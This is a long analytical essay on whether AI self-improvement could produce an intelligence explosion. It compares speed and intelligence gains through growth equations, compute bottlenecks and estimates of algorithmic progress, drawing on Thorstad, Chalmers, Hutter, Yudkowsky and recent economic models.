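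A test for an explosion should look for shrinking loops rather than shrinking doubling times. If a system squares its capability once a year, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but it never reaches a singularity. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third also looks explosive, but if that pattern continued, capability would grow faster than any exponential and still remain finite.

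### Harder research, slow factories and physical limits

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that rapid growth would last long enough to matter. He considers it an extraordinary claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and thinks it needs stronger evidence than a period of accelerating growth. For example, a 1960 model fitted to past population growth implied an infinite world population by 2026, but the actual population that year was a little over 8 billion.

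One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold. Faster researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

At one doubling every two years, that period included about 21 doublings, so this figure means each took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If the same increase applies in the thought experiment, where each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, the second doubling takes 1.14 years instead of 1, and the whole series takes about 4.7 years instead of 4.

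| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Calendar time for the first three doublings, in years | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 14% more | 2, 1.14, 0.65 | 4.7 years |
| 41% more | 2, 1.41, 1 | 6.8 years |
| twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | infinite |
| three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | infinite |

Rising difficulty therefore prevents a singularity only if each doubling needs at least twice as much research as the last. Chip speed grows with the square of research time in the third row and in proportion to research time in the fourth. This agrees with Moravec's result, which Ord reports, that quadratic progress in chips is enough for a singularity and linear progress is not.

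The 18-fold figure still leaves room for Thorstad's objection. The figure is based on transistor counts, and doubling the number of transistors does not always double a program's speed, especially if the program's steps depend on each other. Each doubling may also become harder at a faster rate as chips approach their limits. And the calculation assumes that only the researchers' thinking takes time.

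That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Thorstad points out that if only nine tenths of a process can be made faster, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Suppose the first doubling takes 1.8 years of thinking, which speeds up with each doubling, and 0.2 years of manufacturing, which doesn't. The first four doublings then take 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43 years, and later ones approach a minimum of 0.2. Speed eventually grows about 32-fold a year, but there is no singularity. If manufacturing takes one of the original two years, speed can never double more than once a year.

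Thorstad lists mining, building factories and generating energy among the things nobody could speed up a thousandfold overnight. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes fast robots for this reason. Robots might build a factory faster, but some steps in making a chip are chemical reactions, and these don't speed up when the engineers think faster. A program can also get faster without new hardware by switching to a faster algorithm that gives the same results, but it can't go below the minimum number of steps its task requires.

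Physics also limits how fast computers can get. According to Thorstad, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip takes so much power that the chip may overheat. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless series, but thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the limits of what is possible. Hutter makes a similar point about today's computers.

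Both sides could be right, because the limits of physics may be far away while those of silicon chips are close. If computers can double in speed 20 more times, physical limits cut off only the last two minutes of the four-year series. If they can double only three more times, the explosion is just an eightfold speed-up over three and a half years. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers, to end in the 2020s. A thousandfold speed-up may therefore need a different kind of hardware, and we can't predict when that hardware will arrive from a series based on past progress in silicon.

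### What the researchers would notice

For the researchers on the chips, progress in the four-year series never speeds up, because by their own clocks computers still double in speed every two years. Like the people in Hutter's simulated society, they could detect the speed-up only by looking at the real world, where the planets would seem to move more and more slowly. If the speed went to infinity, an endless future would pass for them within our four years, and the outside world would seem to stop. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole seems to a distant observer to take forever to disappear, but for the astronaut the fall takes a finite time.

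People outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening on the chips. In Hutter's account, they could record some of it and study it in slow motion, until their recording equipment also became too slow. If only speed had increased, the recording would show ordinary people doing ordinary research. A patient viewer could understand all of it, although watching a thousand years of work would take a thousand years. If the researchers had also become far more intelligent, slow motion would not be enough to make their work understandable.

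Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion, and asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside experiences one. But the people outside would still receive the results. If the chips ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, a century of research would reach them in about five weeks.

### Chalmers's argument with "faster" in place of "more intelligent"

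Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion in three steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way:

1. There will be AI before long.
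2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He assumes that speed alone is not intelligence, so we can test how much of his argument depends on intelligence by replacing intelligence with speed. "AI" then means a machine that thinks like an average person at a person's speed, "AI+" means the same machine running faster than any person thinks, and "AI++" means the same machine running enormously faster.

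The first premise still applies, because it already requires only a machine that matches an average person. The second is easier to defend for speed than for intelligence. For intelligence, Chalmers needs a method of building AI that people can extend to produce more intelligent systems. He doubts that brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, is such a method, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. But engineers can make an emulation faster by running it on a faster computer.

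The third premise depends on Good's loop, in which each machine can design a better machine than its own designer could. If speed replaces intelligence, the claim becomes that a faster system can create something faster than anything its builder could. This is false if "can create" means "can ever create", because two systems with the same input-output behaviour produce the same designs from the same information. The slower system would eventually design every chip that the faster one does.

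The claim can be true if "can create" means "can create within a year", because in that time the faster system gets further through the same series of designs, provided such a series exists. In Chalmers's argument, we can expect another step because each system is better at design than the last. In the speed version, the designer never gets better, so we have to assume that a human-level designer with enough time would keep finding faster chips. If so, machines will do human-level thinking extremely fast, up to the limits of the hardware.

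Greater speed alone would still be an enormous change, and it might lead to AI++ in the original sense. Chalmers notes that emulated brains on fast hardware could create AI+ much sooner than biological researchers could. But the emulated researchers would still have to discover how to build a more intelligent system. Speed would let them make such a discovery sooner, but would not guarantee that it was within their ability.

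Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, and a second capacity we care about that can reach any level if the first is high enough. Speed might amplify itself, but it can't raise chess ability to any level in every system, since Walsh's dog can't play chess at any speed. So the argument works only for abilities that keep improving as a system gets more time, and only for systems that can use the time.

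### Twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent

Chalmers thinks speed and intelligence explosions work particularly well together. He imagines that each system takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. In calendar time, the generations take 2, 1, 1/2, … years, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years.

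The systems' intelligence comes from the 10 percent gains, and the doublings in speed only make the systems arrive sooner. Chalmers suggests that AI++ might require 100 times human intelligence. At 10 percent per generation, that takes 49 generations, because 1.1^49 is about 107. With the speed gains, the 49th generation arrives less than a microsecond before the four years end. Without them, each generation takes two years and the same system arrives after 98 years.

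The singularity itself matters little here. If the speed gains stopped after ten doublings, every later generation would take about 17 hours, and the 49th would arrive only four weeks after the four-year mark. Shrinking gains in intelligence matter far more. If these gains halve with each generation, the systems still reach any given speed within four years, but their total gain in intelligence stays below about 21 percent.

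Chalmers responds to the worry about diminishing returns by saying that a small gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would still produce "at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion". This is reasonable for work that mainly needs time, but it is a weaker claim than the conclusion that there will be AI++, and the two are easy to confuse.

### From hardware to intelligence

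Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* moves from a claim about hardware to one about intelligence. Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant amount of design effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, a rate he considers roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. He infers that each further unit of intelligence takes less effort as a system becomes more intelligent. If the system then supplies the effort itself, he concludes, its intelligence reaches infinity in another 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant but rose 18-fold, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent.

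Thorstad finds a similar shift in Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. He adds that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is poor evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines.

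Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites the chess and weather results of Thompson and colleagues, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But if speed really went to infinity, there would still be an explosion. Ability that grew only with the logarithm of speed would reach infinity at the same moment, because logarithms have no upper limit. Ord uses this to show that choosing a linear or logarithmic scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity.

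The objection is much stronger if speed has a limit. If each doubling of speed adds the same amount of ability, a millionfold speed-up adds only about 20 times as much as the first doubling did. Some abilities gain even less because they level off. Whether a large but finite speed-up is enough for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on what the faster researchers can discover and how much harder each discovery makes the next one.

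## What do current growth models treat as improvement, and what holds it back?

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how technology grows when good ideas get harder to find. A single number in the equation represents how much harder each discovery makes the next one. Recent work on recursive self-improvement applies the same equation to AI research done by AI systems.

### The growth equation and its threshold

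Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^a · A^(1−b)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent a is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If a is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8). The exponent b is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of technology takes 2^b times as long as the last.

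A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep technology growing even exponentially. Jones suggested that technology has still grown exponentially because the population has grown.

AI researchers change this because better technology produces more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study what follows when AI automates research. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, their AI does research as well as a person, and A measures how efficiently it uses computers. The amount of AI labour is the compute available for research, C, multiplied by this efficiency:

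L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^a · A^(1−b) = δ · C^a · A^(1+a−b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^a · A^(a−b)

If compute is fixed, each doubling of efficiency (A) doubles the AI workforce. This makes research 2^a times as fast, but the next doubling is 2^b times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises with A when a is greater than b, stays constant when they are equal, and falls when a is smaller.

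Suppose a is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year. Three values of b give very different futures:

| b | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% less | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | the same | 5 years | 10 years | infinite |
| 1.0 | 15% more | 6.7 years | 20.2 years | infinite |

In the first row, efficiency reaches infinity after 7.7 years, but only because the equation leaves out the minimum time that any real loop of improvement takes. If a is 1, growth accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, which is the same threshold as in the four-year series of chip doublings.

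Only the ratio a/b matters for the threshold, and we can estimate it from past growth. If technology and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the extra labour must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Then a times the growth rate of labour equals b times the growth rate of technology, so a/b is technology's growth rate divided by labour's. For example, if software became four times as efficient while research effort doubled, the ratio would be 2.

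Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their range for the ratio as 1 to 4 and compares it with other estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The ranges around the chess and vision estimates all include 1, so they are compatible with growth that either speeds up or slows down.

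Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we also assume that the equation keeps the same form, so more precise estimates would not settle the question. A ratio of 1.2 is evidence for acceleration only if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

Davidson and colleagues also include two feedback loops that reach beyond AI software. Progress in one research field helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

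### More researchers of the same ability

In L = C · A, efficiency (A) counts only as extra labour. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast, but each researcher can still do only what it could do before.

For this reason, Ord says that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Modelling efficiency lets economists avoid measuring intelligence. Ord also regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. The fastest route would presumably combine the two.

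That is a good reason to think the model understates what research labour could achieve. But the equation also leaves out things that would slow researchers down, such as experiments that take months, so the model isn't a lower bound on real progress.

Hutter was much more doubtful about fixed compute. He imagined a society of software minds running on computers that never improve. They would still produce inventions, art and fashions, and their society might collapse, but he found an intelligence explosion implausible "even with algorithmic improvements". If the society got more computers and used them only to add inhabitants, each inhabitant's intelligence would stay bounded. The society as a whole might become far more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

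The growth models predict an explosion of labour, while Hutter doubts an explosion of intelligence, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Fixed compute also limits labour, because a computer that performs a fixed number of operations a second can't run an unlimited number of researchers if each needs some minimum number of operations.

This minimum may be a long way off. Hutter quotes estimates of up to 10^16 operations a second for the human brain, and Hall's lower guess for highly optimised software was 10^13. If AI researchers began at the first figure and reached the second, the same chips would run 1,000 times as many of them. Those ten or so doublings take less than six years in the first row of the table. Growth would then stop unless the researchers also changed what they could do, but a thousandfold increase in research labour would still be enormous.

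### Tasks that AI researchers can't do

Tadepalli points out that if a model treats research as a single quantity of labour, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This resembles the claim that a dog could play chess if it thought fast enough. To avoid this implausible result, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

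Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If AI can do half the research tasks and its labour on them becomes unlimited, human researchers can concentrate on the other half. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others, research output then rises to at most about 5.9 times what people alone produce. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, the limits fall to 2 times and 10 times.

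Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, it has to spread the same amount of labour across them. Research output cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour, so if the available chips supply as much labour as the human staff, automating more tasks can at most double output.

Tadepalli measures progress in capability and efficiency by their returns, and growth accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges that the evidence allows, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an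 explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the sets.

Tadepalli's capability estimate depends on the strong assumption that a model can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Under Tadepalli's assumption, each doubling of the length a model can handle automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. But a short task that needs an original idea may be harder for AI than a long routine one. If so, the last human tasks would take longer to automate than the estimate implies.

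Efficiency in this model also includes more than speed. If an AI system writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the gain as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent piece of work as equal to a larger amount of adequate work on the same task. A change in behaviour can appear as a gain in efficiency, so we can't conclude from the 80 percent figure that an explosion depends most on making the same programs faster.

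### More copies or faster copies

The equation L = C · A gives the same result whether a gain in efficiency goes into more AI researchers or faster ones. Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 AI researchers at human speed, and its software becomes ten times as efficient. The company can run 10,000 researchers at human speed or 1,000 at ten times that speed. Both choices give it 10,000 years of research labour per calendar year.

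If a is 0.8, ten times as many researchers make progress only about 6.3 times as fast, because some of their work overlaps. But if 1,000 researchers and everything they depend on speed up tenfold, they make the same discoveries in a tenth of the time, because the speedup adds no duplicated work.

The threshold changes as well. If N researchers put every gain in efficiency into speed, each calendar year contains A years of their own time, so

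dA/dt = A · δ · N^a · A^(1−b) = δ · N^a · A^(2−b)

Growth now accelerates whenever b is below 1, whatever the value of a. With values like a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, growth slows if the gains go to copies and accelerates if they go to speed, so that choice would decide whether there is an explosion.

However, an owner can't always choose between running more copies and running one copy faster. Some efficiency gains reduce the number of calculations that chips do in parallel without shortening the sequence of steps that must run one after another. These gains free chips for another copy but may not make the first copy faster.

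Adding copies may also speed up progress less than the equation implies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the usual models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and probably do so several times.

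Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology that lets researchers divide their work and combine the results. An example is software for coordinating a team of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual threshold for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

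A new copy of an AI researcher has the advantage of starting with everything the other copies know, so it doesn't need years of training. But Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, because copies of one mind tend to share its biases. Hall had the same worry about a single mind getting stuck, and making the copies faster would not solve this problem.

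*AgentRxiv* (2025) gives a small example of the cost of copying. Three automated laboratories that shared their papers reached a given accuracy sooner than one working alone, but they cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a thousand laboratories. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

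### A researcher who only thinks faster

Faster copies avoid most of this duplication, but they still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a researcher spends 100 days on a project, 70 of them thinking and 30 waiting for results. If the researcher thinks ten times as fast, the 70 days become 7 and the project takes 37 days, making it 2.7 times as fast overall. If thinking took no time, the project would still take 30 days, making it 3.3 times as fast.

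This is Thorstad's point that the slow part of a process limits the whole. Reducing the number of experiments has a very different effect:

| Speed of thought | Pace with 30 days of waiting | Pace with 15 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Halving the time spent waiting for experiments raises the pace of research by less than a fifth for a researcher who thinks at the original speed, but doubles it for one whose thinking takes no time. Researchers who think faster therefore gain more from choosing their experiments well.

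The researcher could also start other projects while waiting and so finish more in a year, but this wouldn't help when each project depends on the results of the last. Extra copies of the researcher don't shorten such a series either. According to Trammell, more compute lets a laboratory run more series of experiments at once, but only a technical advance, such as a faster chip, can shorten each series. Faster hardware can therefore both speed up the researcher's thinking and make computer experiments finish sooner.

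In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats speed as one of several investments an AI system could make in itself. The system could use its work to obtain a larger mind, a faster one or a better design, and the value of each investment depends on how much further work it makes possible. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for centuries, but they have never been able to speed up their own neurons. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that could speed itself up should improve much faster than human civilisation has.

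He also described how returns on computing power could be too small for this. If w units of work improve a system's performance only by log w, reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. A million units of work give a gain of about 20 (with base-2 logarithms), and adding those 20 units to the million raises the next gain by less than 0.0001. Under these assumptions, even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The same would be true of one von Neumann running millions of times faster, so the limit here is the difficulty of the problems rather than waiting time.

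Yudkowsky's general reply to obstacles is that an intelligent system looks for ways round them. He contrasts it with a pile of uranium, in which engineers can slow the reaction by inserting a rod that absorbs neutrons. Unlike the uranium, an AI system may rearrange its activities around whatever is slowing it down. For a fast researcher, thinking takes little time compared with running experiments, so it makes sense to think much longer about each experiment before running it. Its work would then no longer follow the fixed 70 and 30 days in the example. But nobody can say in advance how many experiments the extra thought would replace, and this is the main disagreement about experiments in AI research.

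### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which uses a great deal of compute. In a software-only explosion, the number of chips stays fixed while research labour multiplies. Sceptics, including the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would then hold back progress, because researchers eventually have to test each idea at scale. Such a shortage can slow a laboratory even if each experiment is short.

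*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) showed that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily research labour can replace compute. The elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

The difference between an elasticity above 1 and one below 1 becomes very large as labour grows. Suppose labour and compute start at 1 unit each and have equal weight, and compute then stays fixed:

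| Research labour | Research output, elasticity 2 | Research output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | just under 2 |

If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that a is greater than b. If it is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion without AI.

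They estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they compared labour with raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which favours an explosion. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and the estimate was −0.10. That value is impossible in the model but statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

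The estimates differ so much because the largest models grew very quickly. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, but the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. So whether research became cheaper or more expensive depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

The data are too weak to decide between these estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it keeps the number of full-size experiments constant.

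The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above the threshold of 1 to below it. Even so, 0.89 is too close to 1 to settle the matter. The companies were also employing people in those years, so their choices may be a poor guide to what happens when research labour becomes thousands of times more plentiful.

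Eth and Davidson reply to the sceptics that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to do so, so the same chips could run more experiments of a given quality. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model, if an algorithm makes experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same factor, the number of full-size experiments that the chips can support doesn't change. The reply therefore works only if laboratories can keep learning from experiments of a fixed quality, without needing better ones for each new generation of models.

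Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data as possible shortages that could weaken the loop. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so the 49 percent figure doesn't indicate how often a shortage of it would prevent an explosion.

### Better-chosen experiments

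More thought can reduce the need for compute if researchers use it to design experiments more carefully or to rule out bad ones. Whitfill and Wu give this as the main reason labour might replace compute. A fast researcher could examine a hundred possible experiments and run only the most promising. But if it can't pick out promising experiments better than chance, examining more doesn't help.

Small experiments are the clearest case. Suppose a laboratory has enough research compute for one full-size training run. If its researchers can reliably predict a full-size model's behaviour from a run a thousandth of the size, they can test 1,000 ideas instead of one. If they learn to predict it from runs a ten-thousandth of the size, they can test 10,000. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability fixed in their estimates, which in effect assumes that AI researchers are no better than people at learning from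 small experiments.

Getting better at choosing experiments would raise the number of useful experiments without more chips, even if extra labour can't replace any experiments. This improvement means learning more from the same results, which is a change in behaviour that a pure speed-up can't provide. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, treats this skill as a second channel of feedback because it produces more progress from each unit of experimental compute.

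Tadepalli acknowledges that the two-part model leaves out an explosion driven by research judgment beyond the human level. In the model, a research director with much better judgment than any person is only a more efficient worker at directing research. If experiments are the main limit, such a director could be worth more than any number of faster researchers with ordinary judgment. That advantage would end once only full-size experiments could answer the remaining questions.

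## Are the gains made in AI so far gains in speed or in learning?

In growth models, a more efficient AI system counts as extra research labour, whether its programs run faster or learn more from the same data. AI research has produced both kinds of gain, and we can sort them by what each improvement leaves unchanged.

A laboratory can improve two programs, the training program and the model it produces. The training program works through text or practice problems to set the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The model then answers questions. If engineers only make the training program faster, they get the same model sooner. If they only make the model faster, its users get the same answers sooner.

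### Improvements that leave the answers alone

A chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, so engineers can gain a lot of speed by rewriting the code that runs on it. Attention is the calculation by which a language model relates each word to the others. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the same attention formula but uses the chip's slower memory far less. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained up to three times as fast with this code.

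Even exact methods like this one can change an answer slightly, because chips round their results, which means the order in which they add numbers can matter. In a common number format that keeps about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Code that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits of a result, and occasionally change a word in a model's output.

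Speculative decoding makes a model write faster without changing the probability of anything it writes. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the weights for each one. Checking five tokens together takes hardly longer than writing one, because the chip fetches the weights only once. So a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together.

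Suppose the next word is either "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, while the small model, which drafts the word, gives them 80 and 20. The program accepts every drafted "dog", accepts a drafted "cat" three times in four, and replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog". "Cat" then appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of cases and "dog" in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 percent, which matches the large model's probabilities. In general, if p is the large model's probability for a token and q the small model's, the program accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it picks a token from those where p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

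Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias measured speed-ups of two to three times with this method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). Total arithmetic rises because the large model also checks drafts that it rejects, but the time falls because fewer steps have to run one after another.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip has a quarter as much data to fetch. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program has to round every weight to one of them, which shifts the model's answers a little. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that a compressed model can keep its overall test score while many individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong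 to right. Quantisation therefore changes the model's input-output behaviour, even when average scores make it look like a pure speed-up.

### Improvements that change what a model learns

The transformer, the architecture (arrangement of calculations) behind most of today's language models, improved both learning and speed. Before 2017, many language models used an architecture called an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier word directly, so it learns different things from the same text. It also processes all the words of a training passage at once, so it makes better use than an LSTM does of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

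An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of examples. A better optimiser can reach a given level of error with fewer examples, which is a gain in sample efficiency.

Better data changes the model without changing how the training program learns. After engineers remove spam and duplicates from the training text, the program would still learn the same things from the same data, but it produces a different model because its input has changed.

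In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success, such as getting a sum right. The training program then strengthens whatever led to the reward. Laboratories use this method to train reasoning models. Like the program that matches misspelt names, these models give better answers but take longer to produce them.

Laboratories often turn a speed gain into a learning gain. If a company has planned three months of training and its code becomes twice as fast, it is unlikely to stop after six weeks. It can train a larger model or use more text, and the resulting model will probably give better answers. Training with a fixed budget is an anytime algorithm, so faster code can change the model even though the code computes the same thing.

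### One number for three kinds of progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method needs compute C and a new one reaches the same performance with C/f, the gain is f.

This number can hide very different improvements. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 chip-hours to reach a certain score, and then makes three changes in turn:

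| Change | Chip-hours needed | Operations needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| The code runs twice as fast | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| An equivalent algorithm halves the operations per example | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| A new optimiser needs half as many examples | 125 | 25% | 50% |

The laboratory has made an eightfold gain in chip-hours, a fourfold gain in operations and a twofold gain in examples. A competitor could also get down to 125 chip-hours, and report the same eightfold gain, by needing an eighth as many examples and changing nothing else. The competitor would then need only a quarter as much text as the first laboratory, which would matter if suitable text ran short.

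Counting operations instead of hours should exclude gains from faster code. However, many companies don't publish how many operations they used, so outsiders estimate the number from the chips, the training time and a typical rate of use. If a company's code uses its chips unusually well, this estimate is too low, and the company's learning methods look more efficient than they are. All three kinds of improvement can therefore affect the measured figure.

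Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a curve to published results for hundreds of models to separate the effect of more compute from that of newer methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the estimated gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold, which means the compute needed for a given result halved roughly every nine months. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which over eleven years corresponds to a gain of between nearly 90 million-fold and about 700-fold. The data end before laboratories began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning.

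Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the change from an LSTM to a transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements must have overlapping effects.

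Much of the missing gain may appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better predictions, and they estimated it at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. Increasing the amount of training text as fast as model size also mattered more at large scale. Laboratories had been spending most of their extra compute on larger models until DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate.

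Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to the new balance between model size and amount of training text, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. Measured in doublings, the first two make up 88 percent of the total. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights, while GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, had 175 billion.

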